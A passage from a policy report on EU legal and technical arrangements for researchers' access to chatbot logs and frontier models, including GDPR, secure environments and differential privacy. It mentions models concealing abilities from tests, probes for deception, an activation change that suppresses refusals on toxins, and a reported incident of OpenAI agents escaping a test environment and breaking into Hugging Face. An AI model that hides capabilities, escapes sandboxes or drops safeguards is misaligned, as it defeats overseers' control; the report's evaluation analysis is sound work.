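A ban on all research that might improve capabilities would exclude a lot of useful safety work, since more reliable models are often more useful. But if any safety benefit were enough, a company could describe almost any product improvement as safety research. The best test is whether the team needs each experiment to answer the question in its clause. Project B may report the five-point gain as a side effect, but may not spend the next month trying to increase it to ten. This test does not prevent others from using the published method, so publishing a particularly powerful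 technique needs a separate review.

### Unexpected findings

Researchers often notice things they were not looking for. While reading conversations about delusions, the Project A team might find that the chatbot gives users working instructions for a poison. The clause should allow the team to record the finding and report it to the developer and the competent regulator. Searching the whole dataset for more poison recipes would be a new study, so the team should request an amendment.

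The GDPR would often be more permissive than this. If the new study counts as scientific research, the presumption of compatibility applies again, though the team must check its legal basis and its Article 9 exception. But the presumption does not override a contract or permit, so if the team promised to study only delusions, it must keep that promise even if data protection law would allow it to study poisons.

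For donated chats, the permitted purpose depends more on what the donors agreed to. Under the EDPB's draft, people can consent to an area of research before the researchers know every project it will include, and a project may develop in an unexpected direction within that area. Donors who agreed to research on chatbots and mental health could therefore expect a follow-up study on loneliness. For the poison study, the team would have to ask the donors again or find another legal basis.

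If a recent conversation suggests that a user is in danger, or that somebody plans to harm a neighbour, the team can't wait for an amendment and may not know who the user is. The clause should name a contact at the developer who can identify the user and act immediately. Similarly, the European Health Data Space requires researchers to inform the access body of significant findings about a person's health.

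### Replication by another team

Replication means repeating a study to see whether its results hold. The EDPB accepts that researchers can keep personal data after a project ends if they need it to verify or scrutinise the results, for example during peer review. Before the project starts, they must set the retention period or the criteria for deciding it. If Project A's purpose ended on the day of publication, the developer could demand deletion just as other scientists began to question the results.

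A second university that repeats the study is also doing research, so the presumption applies to it too. It still needs its own legal basis and Article 9 exception, and the first team's contract may not allow it to see the logs. The contract could solve the access problem by allowing any research organisation that accepts the same terms to check the results.

The second team should have access to the original data as well as a new sample. Suppose the first team found 100 harmful conversations in a million, and the second finds 80 in a fresh million. The standard error of the difference is about √(100 + 80), or 13, so a gap of 20 could easily be due to chance. The second team can tell whether the first made a mistake only by analysing the original million again.

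For Project B, the second team also needs the same version of the model. It can check the first team's calculations using the recorded activations, but if the developer has withdrawn the model, it can't repeat the final step of altering those activations. The permission should therefore require the developer to keep the tested versions available for a fixed period.

### Handing results to a regulator

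Suppose Project A finds that a safety update doubled the rate at which the chatbot reinforces delusions, and the team wants to inform the AI Office. The overall rates are not personal data if nobody can identify individuals from them, so the GDPR does not prevent disclosure, but a confidentiality agreement might. The clause should state that the team may give its results to any competent regulator, even if the developer considers them embarrassing or confidential. Regulators have their own duties to protect trade secrets.

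The conversations themselves need more protection. Punishing the developer is not scientific research, so the presumption does not cover handing the logs to a regulator for that purpose. If no law requires the transfer, the team would have to apply the compatibility test and find a legal basis. Users might also find that a study meant to protect them had given their private conversations to the authorities. The team should instead tell the regulator where the evidence is, so that the regulator can use its own powers to demand it from the developer.

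Developers may be less willing to share data voluntarily if researchers can report them to regulators, and some would probably refuse access. But if a university could not tell regulators about a serious danger, its access would do little for the people exposed to that danger, and the developer could still advertise its cooperation with independent scientists.

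## What safeguards would access need?

A purpose clause limits what researchers may do with a developer's data, but it won't stop a careless student from losing a laptop, or a developer from punishing a team whose findings it dislikes. Access also needs safeguards for the users who wrote the conversations, the developer, the public and the researchers. These safeguards can conflict. Access logs, for example, protect users but can expose the team's work to the developer.

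### Are pseudonymised logs still personal data?

Pseudonymised logs, in which codes replace users' names, remain personal data for a developer that keeps the key linking codes to names. If the logs are not personal data for a university that lacks the key, the GDPR does not apply to the university's own work on them.

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar situation in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. Deloitte never received the database linking the codes to people, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation*. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them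 about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, agreed.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, gives three conclusions:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS did not have to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects to establish this.
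- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in all cases. It depends on whether the recipient can identify the people concerned.
- The duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collects the data can identify them at that time. The SRB therefore had to inform the commenters even if Deloitte could not identify them.

The judgment concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does. A developer that plans to share coded logs must therefore tell its users what kind of recipient will get the logs, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone.

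For Project A, the study of how often a chatbot reinforces delusions, the second conclusion probably does not help the university. Deloitte received comments on a single subject, whereas chats can cover any part of a person's life. A user might mention an employer in one conversation, a rare disease in another and a street in a third. The stable code that the team needs for each user links these details, so anyone with a search engine might be able to identify the user without the key.

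Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The guidelines are a draft that was open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The risk of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero, as Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) explains. A legal ban on identifying people can make the risk insignificant, but a contractual ban carries less weight.

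This is a good reason to put the ban in a statute. The European Health Data Space already prohibits researchers from re-identifying patients. A similar ban for chat logs would strengthen the Project A team's contractual promise, but might not make the logs anonymous. The EDPB presumes that people obey the law unless there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that they will break it. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* lists weak enforcement and particularly vulnerable data as possible evidence, and conversations about delusions could well count as vulnerable data.

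A company that stores the logs on the developer's behalf cannot treat them as anonymous merely because it lacks the key. Whether they are anonymous depends on the developer's perspective, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### What the Council would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data to reflect the judgment. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the proposal went further than the Court had and risked narrowing the GDPR's scope, according to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). The Council of the EU kept the existing definition. Its June draft instead added a separate Article 29a on pseudonymisation, and the position it agreed in October covers the subject in Article 25a.

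Under the June draft, pseudonymised data can be non-personal for a recipient, but only if technical and organisational measures actually prevent that recipient from identifying people. The Council of the European Union also added a rule on passing the data on. Suppose the Project A university could not identify anyone in its logs and gave them to a hospital that wanted to repeat the study. If the hospital might be able to match the chats to its patient records, both the transfer and the hospital's analysis would count as processing personal data. Under the Commission's wording, the hospital's ability to identify people would not by itself have made the data personal for the university.

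According to The Paypers, the privacy organisation noyb fears that user IDs and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data was personal. This is a serious concern for online tracking, where the data may be little more than an ID and a list of websites, but less so for chat logs, because the text often indicates who wrote it. A university would be wise to treat the logs as personal data under either version.

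### Inside a secure processing environment

Because coded logs can still identify people, researchers should normally analyse them in a secure processing environment, where an operator controls what they copy or export. A coordinator can require one under the European Commission's delegated regulation on vetted access. If Project A used this route, its work could proceed as follows:

1. **Vetting.** Besides checking the application, the coordinator considers whether the researchers have had training in data security.
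2. **Preparation.** The developer replaces direct identifiers with codes and loads the sample, along with documentation that explains it. The operator documents its security measures for the coordinator.
3. **Login.** Each researcher receives a unique identity and can open only the data that the request covers.
4. **Analysis.** The team runs its software inside the environment. The operator keeps logs that show who had access, and must provide enough computing power for the project.
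5. **Output check.** A researcher who wants to take out a table, a graph or a trained classifier submits it to a checker, who looks for anything that could identify a user or reveal a secret.
6. **Closure.** Access ends on the date in the request, and the developer tells the coordinator within three working days.

The regulation requires the operator to minimise the risk that anyone copies or removes data without permission. It does not describe the output check, but meeting this requirement would be very hard without checking outputs.

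Checkers commonly reject small counts, since a table that shows one affected user in a village may reveal who it is. Larger counts can also reveal individuals when tables are combined. If one table shows 12 affected users in a town and another shows 11 affected users under the age of 80, anyone can work out that one affected user is 80 or older. A checker who sees the tables a month apart may miss this. A classifier trained on the chats may also have memorised some of their text.

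Either the developer or a third party can run the environment. A third party is better for Project A, because a developer that ran the environment could read the team's code and early results. The access logs should go to an auditor, not the developer. The regulation does not specify who pays for the computing power, which could be expensive if a language model has to sort a million conversations.

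Security alone doesn't make an environment useful. *DSA Article 40 after EDMO*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, points out that a secure environment may still contain the wrong data, have poor documentation, lack suitable software or produce results that nobody can verify. It also cites a finding from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) that companies rarely refuse researchers outright, and more often provide data too late, with too many restrictions or in formats unsuitable for reliable measurement.

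### Remote queries and hardware enclaves

With remote queries, researchers send their code to the data and receive only the results. They can first write and test the code on invented conversations. The system then runs it on the real logs, records the query, rejects results about groups below a minimum size and checks the output. OpenMined recommends this as the default for access under the Digital Services Act whenever researchers need more than superficial data. It suggests that the system also produce signed records of each run, so that another team can confirm which code and version of the data produced a result.

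The approach suits counting better than exploration. Project A's software might misclassify fiction as delusion, and the team would discover this only by reading some conversations. The team would therefore need access to a few thousand readable chats in a secure environment, as well as remote queries over the full million. OpenMined's article promotes tools that the organisation itself supports, and presents no trial results.

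A hardware enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, protects secrets on both sides. For Project B, the study of whether a model conceals what it knows, the developer would load encrypted weights and the team would load encrypted prompts. Before either side released its decryption key, the chip would send each side a signed fingerprint of the program inside, so they could check that it was the agreed one. The program would then run the model and output only the agreed results. The developer could not train its next model to pass the test, because it would never see the prompts.

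In 2024 OpenMined tried an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using public stand-ins for the secret model and tests. The trial showed the method can work, but not that it is practical for a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They also think privacy-preserving tools in general must become easier to operate and more efficient for very large computations before developers can rely on them at scale.

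### How much noise does differential privacy need?

Differential privacy protects people from inferences like the one about the user aged 80 or older. It adds random noise to each result so that the result reveals very little about whether any one person is in the data. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M is differentially private with privacy parameter ε if, for every set of possible results S,

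P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.5, one person's data can make a result at most about 1.65 times as likely, since e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

To protect a count, the system usually draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is

*b* = Δ/ε

where Δ is the most that one person can add to the count. About 95 per cent of the time, the noise is smaller than 3*b* in either direction.

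Suppose Project A wants to publish how many harmful conversations a new model version produced, and the true number is 40, each from a different person. The table shows how the noise depends on the number of conversations each person may add to the count, with ε = 0.5.

| Most conversations per person | Scale of the noise | Where the published count will fall 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 34 to 46 |
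| 5 | 10 | 10 to 70 |
| 50 | 100 | −260 to 340 |

If each person may contribute up to 50 conversations, the noise obscures the true count, even though nobody in the example had more than one harmful conversation. The noise must be large enough to protect anyone who might have had 50.

A limit of one conversation per person gives a usable figure but can change what the team measures. If one user had 30 of the 40 harmful conversations and ten others had one each, the count would fall to 11. The team should then report that it counted affected people, not harmful conversations.

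Each additional result reveals a little more. If the team publishes ten counts about the same people with ε = 0.5 each, the total ε is 5, which gives weak protection because e⁵ is about 148. To keep the total at 0.5, each count can use only 0.05, which raises the noise scale to 20 even with one conversation per person. The team therefore has to decide early which results matter most.

In 2020, Facebook used differential privacy to give approved academics noisy statistics about tens of millions of web links that people had shared, through a partnership called Social Science One. In 2021, Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its US users. Differential privacy had protected the people in the dataset, but it gave researchers no way to tell that others were missing. Project A would need an auditor with access to the original logs to check the sample before anyone added noise.

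### Trade secrets and confidentiality terms

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A closed model's weights clearly qualify, and so do the thresholds of its safety filters. An embarrassing test result is harder to classify. The developer could argue that keeping the result secret has commercial value because customers would leave if they knew about it, but that argument would make almost any evidence of harm a trade secret.

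The directive limits developers' control over such information. Under Article 3, a person may study or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty restricts them. A person may also acquire a secret when EU or national law requires or allows it, so a vetted researcher who sees filter thresholds under the Digital Services Act has acquired them lawfully. She could still break the law by publishing them in breach of a confidentiality duty. Article 5 protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. However, a chatbot that reinforces delusions is not necessarily evidence of wrongdoing, and a researcher would learn whether the exception covered her only after the developer had sued.

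A good confidentiality agreement reduces this uncertainty by listing the secret items before the work starts, instead of declaring everything confidential. It should also give the developer a fixed period to point out secrets in a draft paper, and let an independent person decide any dispute. The Council's October position takes a similar approach to device data under the Data Act, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Companies would disclose trade secrets only after they and the user had adopted all necessary confidentiality measures.

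### Keeping the weights secure

One architectural detail that log-probabilities can give away, according to Charnock and colleagues, is a model's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that it computes for each token. This is possible because the model calculates its raw scores for all possible next tokens from that list:

**z** = *U***h**

Here **h** is a list of *d* numbers, *U* is a fixed table of weights, and **z** contains one score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. However many prompts the researcher sends, the scores can vary in only *d* independent ways. If she collects more than *d* full sets of scores, she can calculate *d* with standard algebra. The developer can make this harder by returning probabilities only for the text under test.

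That would not hide the dimension from Project B, because anyone who sees a complete list of activations can count them. The team needs the activations, so the developer must rely on a confidentiality agreement to keep the dimension secret. Charnock and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, someone could reverse engineer the weights themselves from activations and gradients.

Limits on outgoing data can address the more serious risk of someone copying the model. Suppose the weights are a trillion one-byte numbers, or one terabyte. If the system releases at most one gigabyte a day, copying them would take about 1,000 days. Project B's activations could also reach one terabyte if each of 50 million tokens produces 10,000 two-byte numbers. But the team can train the probe on the developer's servers and export only the finished probe, which contains about 10,000 numbers and takes less than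 a second to transfer.

Charnock and colleagues list other safeguards from audited industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's role requires, and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. For the most sensitive material, a company can screen visitors and have them read documents in a supervised room. To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and follow common standards, so that they don't have to negotiate every arrangement from scratch.

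### Dangerous findings

Some results could harm the public if researchers published them in full. Charnock and colleagues warn that test transcripts may contain information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. They suggest redacting dangerous details that the conclusions do not depend on, and restricting high-risk reports to evaluators with strong security.

Suppose Project B finds that changing certain activations stops a model from refusing questions about toxins. The paper could report that refusals fell from 98 to 3 per cent. The exact change and the prompts would go in a restricted annex. The developer and the AI Office would receive the annex at once, and another team could use it in a secure environment to repeat the experiment.

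How long the annex should stay secret depends on who could use it. Outsiders cannot alter the activations of a closed model, so knowing the exact change would help them little unless the weights leaked. But the same method might work on models with public weights, and nobody can repair every copy of those. A delay of a few weeks gives a developer time to fix its own service but doesn't protect those copies.

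The developer should not decide alone what is too dangerous to publish, because it could suppress embarrassing results by claiming that they are dangerous. An independent reviewer could set a deadline and ask the developer to explain how each deleted passage would help an attacker. The EU's code of practice normally allows 30 business days for delaying publication, which would be a reasonable starting point for that deadline.

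### Protecting the researchers

Vetted researchers formally have fairly strong publication rights under the Digital Services Act, since they must promise to publish their results to get access. However, when the coordinator decides on the form of access, it must consider any confidentiality agreement proposed between the lead researcher and the company. That agreement could include a clause letting the company approve papers, which the coordinator should reject.

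People who advise on access should also be independent of the developer. Outside experts consulted by a coordinator about a request must declare that they have no financial or personal ties to the developer or the applicants. The same rule would suit people who check outputs or review dangerous findings.

Researchers who test a public chatbot through ordinary accounts have less protection. A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to bypass the chatbot's safeguards, which some safety tests require. The developer could close a team's accounts halfway through a study or threaten to sue. A "safe harbour" rule would bar such measures against researchers who act in good faith, protect users' data and report serious weaknesses before publishing them. A developer that suspected misuse could still suspend the account, but would have to give reasons and let a regulator review the decision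 within days.

A developer can also retaliate in ways that are harder to prove, for example by slowing the team's connection or rejecting its next application. Minimum service levels and published selection criteria would help expose this. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which covers reports of AI Act infringements, protects people who learn about a breach through their work. An evaluator under contract to a developer has a good claim to that protection, but a professor with an ordinary chatbot account has a less clear one. The directive also would not help a team whose paper describes harm but no breach of the law.

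### Which data needs which safeguards?

| Data | Main safeguards | Cost in research quality | Cost in money and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Pseudonymisation; a secure environment run by a third party; noise in published counts | Noise can hide harm in small groups; papers can rarely quote chats | Computing power; staff to check outputs |
| Training data | Controlled queries that return short extracts or totals | Researchers may miss material they did not think to search for | A search system that the developer must build and maintain |
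| Log-probabilities and activations | Access through an interface or enclave; limits on outgoing data | Teams cannot apply new methods to the data after access ends | Engineers' time; slower experiments in an enclave |
| Weights | Storage on the developer's servers; on-site work in exceptional cases | Researchers must trust, or check by fingerprint, that they are testing the right model | Security screening, travel and supervision |
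| Test results and incident records | Redaction; supervised reading; delayed publication of dangerous details | Redactions may hide why a test failed | Legal and safety review of each document |

Applying the strictest safeguards to everything would waste money and discourage research. If the team writes Project B's prompts carefully, they will contain no personal data, and differential privacy would add noise to the results without protecting anyone.

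### Do secrecy and security justify refusal?

Developers can point to real leaks. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used an app to collect data from Facebook users and their friends, and passed it to a political consultancy. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began giving copies to approved researchers.

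Both cases are strong arguments against giving researchers copies, because the data had left the company's control. They are much weaker arguments against access through an interface or a secure environment, where a dishonest researcher can still remember or photograph a few conversations but would struggle to remove a million. Charnock and colleagues base their optimism about containing leaks mainly on technical research and experience in other industries, not on a count of leaks from past evaluations.

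Developers also sell some of the access they might call too dangerous for researchers. Charnock and colleagues mention that customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The comparison is not exact, because evaluators want fewer restrictions than customers get, but it is hard to see why a vetted university team with a secure connection should have less access than a paying customer.

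The evidence is weakest for deep access to the most capable models, because few outsiders have had it. A developer could reasonably start by giving one team access to one layer of activations for a short trial, and extend the access if nothing went wrong. Secure environments are a more established solution for logs and test results, and a general appeal to confidentiality is not a good reason to withhold that data.

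A developer that refuses access should have to identify the harm that would remain despite the safeguards. For instance, it might show that 200 of its test prompts can switch off its biology filter. That would be a good reason to withhold those 200 prompts, but not the rest of the test results.

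## Should researchers get a legal right of access to frontier models?

A developer that refuses a university's request for access rarely has to justify its decision. Companies with services designated under the Digital Services Act must justify a refusal to a regulator, but the AI Act's access powers are for the Commission's own investigations. Reformers disagree about whether the law should require developers to give researchers more access, and which law should do so.

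### Widening the Digital Services Act

Pierri and colleagues argue that large language models such as ChatGPT already meet all of the Digital Services Act's criteria. They say these models are intermediary services that millions of Europeans use and that can create systemic risks in the Act's sense, for example by influencing elections. The Commission later designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which settled part of the argument in their favour.

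More designations could follow without any new law, and each would open another company's data to vetted researchers. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Commission would not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* advises services with search or recommendation features and a large EU audience to expect designation eventually.

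This approach may not cover every chatbot, though. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. A chatbot without web access does not fit that definition. It may not be an intermediary service either, because it writes its own answers.

Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to cover such services reliably, perhaps by adding a category for very large generative AI services. This would also end the dispute over ChatGPT's ordinary chats and so help Project A, which studies how often a chatbot reinforces delusions. It would do little for Project B, which tests whether a model conceals what it knows, because Article 40 only gives researchers data that a company already holds.

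### Adding researchers to the AI Act

The AI Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, can cover a dangerous model even if it has few users. Lawmakers could amend the AI Act to give vetted researchers some of the access the Commission has when it evaluates a model. By October 2026, more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection from retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. This amendment would meet much of that demand, but it seems to have no prominent sponsor yet.

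The technical case for such an article is strong. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an ability during a test leaves the same record as one that never had it, so questioning the model cannot prove that the ability is absent. They compared 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks and found that many presume evidence that outside testers cannot obtain with their current access.

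Access to a model's internals can supply some of that evidence. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If only 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged responses would be deceptive. Researchers would still have to investigate the flagged responses, for instance by altering the model's activations.

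Despite their diagnosis, Seth and Sankarapu do not want new legal mandates in the near term. They would add probes and similar methods to the voluntary testing agreements that developers already have with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They consider research on models' internals too immature to verify the most serious safety claims by itself. That is a good reason not to make a probe score a legal condition for releasing a model, but a weaker reason to keep researchers out, because the methods will probably improve faster if more people can test them on the most capable models.

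### Matching access to risk

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that public bodies decide who may use which AI systems.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Records of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning, with deliberately limited models | Anyone, even anonymously; the weights can be public | None required |
| 2 | Research and development below the frontier | Broad at the lower end; registered users under stricter terms as capability rises | Identified users and recorded use |
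| 3 | Work that needs the most capable models | Vetted organisations; nobody can download the weights | Full logs that identify each user |

An assessor scores each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest score determines the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, use and safety)

An agent with modest test scores could therefore fall into Tier 3 if it can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and govern access to them.

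The scheme mainly regulates who may use a model, rather than who has a right to the developer's data. It requires structured access for auditors in Tiers 2 and 3, which might help the Project B team. Project A would not benefit, because even a limited model can agree with a user's delusions, and nobody has to record how people use a Tier 1 model. A right to conversation logs should therefore depend on how many people use a chatbot as well as on what it can do.

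### How far do voluntary programmes go?

Developers have offered outsiders more access since September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

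In November, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes their terms:

- METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR itself had proposed in October.
- Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which staff Apollo can interview.
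- Transluce can see only the models and safety documents, and speak only to the researchers, that OpenAI has approved in advance.
- Goodfire will have "deep access" to internal models and systems, which the announcement does not define.

Mother Jones argues that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article relies largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

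Publication rights are also in dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position towards some evaluators. It said that evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications if they have worked with it before, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval rights over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

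Anthropic's distinction is bad for university teams, since most of them would be new evaluators whose papers the company could block.

Voluntary access can be limited even after a serious incident. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation, in August, consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers could examine only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information. It also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, according to RBC-Ukraine, though the researchers said their main conclusions remained the same.

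Voluntary programmes are still valuable. A researcher who spends four months inside a developer gets far more access than any EU law offers, and companies can start such projects without waiting for Parliament. But the company decides whom to invite and can stop inviting researchers. According to Pierri and colleagues, the official observer of Meta's research collaboration on the 2020 US election concluded that laws enabling independent research were indispensable.

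In March 2024, more than 100 researchers asked AI developers for a legal and technical safe harbour, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind wrote that companies had weak duties to share risk information with governments and none to share it with civil society, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. The AI Act has since strengthened companies' duties to regulators in the EU, but it has done much less for civil society.

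### A combined design

These approaches could work together. Under the design below, a statute would oblige the developer to give access, a regulator would approve each project, and a neutral intermediary would run the secure environment. The design is this report's own analysis, and none of the authors discussed here proposes all of it.

For social media, *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes secure enclaves, differential privacy, wider access for more trusted researchers, and stronger enforcement. It examines 19 designated services up to the end of 2024 and concludes that the barriers to access are institutional and not technical. That conclusion is plausible for posts and conversation logs, but less convincing for a frontier model's activations, because enclaves are still difficult to run at that scale.

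A new article in the AI Act would require developers of models with systemic risk, as the Act defines it, to share existing records with vetted researchers and run the models on the researchers' prompts. The Digital Services Act would require providers of all very large chatbots to share conversation logs, whether or not a conversation involved a search.

Researchers would apply for vetting through one portal. Digital Services Coordinators would decide on access to conversation logs, as they do now under Article 40, and the AI Office would decide on access to models. Each approval would contain a purpose clause and specify the form of access.

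For Project A, the intermediary would draw the sample from the developer's complete logs, store it and check what the team exports. For Project B, the weights would stay on the developer's servers. The intermediary would run the gateway that sends prompts to the model and returns the results, and store the records of the team's work where the developer cannot see them.

Some of this is already possible:

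| Part | Under today's law | What needs new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Vetted access to ChatGPT from January 2027, with a dispute over chats that involve no search | Clear coverage of all chats on every very large chatbot |
| Test results and incident records | Access under Article 40 if they concern a designated service and its risks | A duty for every developer of a model with systemic risk |
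| New prompts and activations | Voluntary access, or work on an evaluation that the Commission defines | A duty to run the model for researchers' own projects |
| Neutral intermediary | A third party can run the secure environment | A guaranteed role and a levy on developers to pay for it |
| Protection for researchers | Contracts and the promises in the code of practice | A statutory safe harbour |

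The regulator would also have to decide how much access each project needs. Goyal and colleagues studied this by training small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying how much of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and the size of its network.

Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Seeing one layer of activations greatly helped the auditor detect lies by four language models, but further layers added little. More access did not always help when the auditor met kinds of lies it had not trained on.

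The third audit is particularly relevant to a compulsory right, because an unwilling developer might cheat. The auditor had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Deep access was decisive in this audit, and access to the layers closest to the input helped most.

These results support giving the Project B team one layer of activations to start. If deeper layers would reveal trade secrets, the Office could sometimes order extra queries or computing time instead. But the evidence is limited because the lie-detection test used models with public weights and the other two used small classifiers. A statute should therefore let the regulator choose the level of access for each project.

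### Objections to a compulsory right

Industry opposes new digital rules in general. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asks for a moratorium on new regulation and proportionate implementation of the AI Act in its *Response to the European Commission’s Digital Fitness Check Consultation* (2026). Meta (2026) told the Commission that regulation is a primary cause of Europe's declining digital competitiveness. It noted that Europe's share of the global market value of technology, media and telecoms companies fell from 30 per cent in 2000 to 7 per cent today. That period began 18 years before the GDPR applied, so the figure does not show how much of the fall regulation caused.

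The civil society group Liberties, in its *Response to the Call for Evidence for the Digital Fitness Check* (2026), disputes that rules protecting people's rights inherently harm business. Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, accepts in its *Consultation "Digital Fitness Check"* (2026) that the laws have become complex but wants better coordination instead of deregulation. These positions concern digital law as a whole, so they are weak evidence of how either side would judge a well-designed right of access.

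Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, and the risk grows with the number of projects. If each project had a 1 per cent chance of a leak, 50 projects would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This is a reason to limit outgoing data rather than to ban access. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The bar on working at two developers seems reasonable during a project, but the intermediary should do the watching, so that the developer cannot follow a critical team's work.

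At an assumed price of 20 euros per million tokens, Project B's 50 million tokens would cost 1,000 euros. Staff would cost far more. If 20 projects a year each took two months of an engineer's time, a developer would need three or four full-time engineers. A leading developer can afford that, but a small one might struggle, so a levy should depend on revenue.

CCIA Europe complains that different laws make companies assess the same risks several times, and wants regulators to accept one assessment under several laws. Mondaq also warns that ChatGPT's new duties do not fit neatly with those under the AI Act. A right of access could follow CCIA's principle by letting developers give researchers the documents they have already prepared for the AI Office. The research would overlap less with the Office's work, because the Office checks compliance while a university can investigate a problem that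 no regulator has noticed.

The regulator may have too few staff to vet applications on time. If six officials each need 15 working days per application, they can decide 32 cases within the Article 40 time limit of 80 working days. If 50 new applications arrive in every 80-day period, the backlog will grow by 18 each time. Standard forms and a quicker procedure for replications would help, but the regulator would still need enough staff.

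A legal right of access also needs enforcement. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes a tracker of applications for access to X's public data. None of the researchers in it had obtained direct access, and some had received repeated requests for further information. The tracker includes only applications that researchers chose to report. X promised to speed up its decisions and provide free access through its interface, and the Commission accepted these commitments in July 2026. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports a call for a new agency, which might also vet researchers.

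Developers could credibly threaten to withhold models from Europe. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU because of the regulatory environment. But the direct cost of researcher access is unlikely to make a developer withdraw a popular chatbot. Even 10 million euros a year would be about five cents for each of ChatGPT's 185.6 million search users in the EU. Developers would worry more about delays and exposed secrets. A right that applied only after release would not delay a launch, and the gateway would protect the weights.

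The threat is more serious for a specialised model with few European customers, since its developer would lose little by staying out of the EU market. EU researchers might then get no access to a particularly dangerous model. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring access only to conversation logs and test results at first, then phasing in access to activations.

### Is there a legislative opening?

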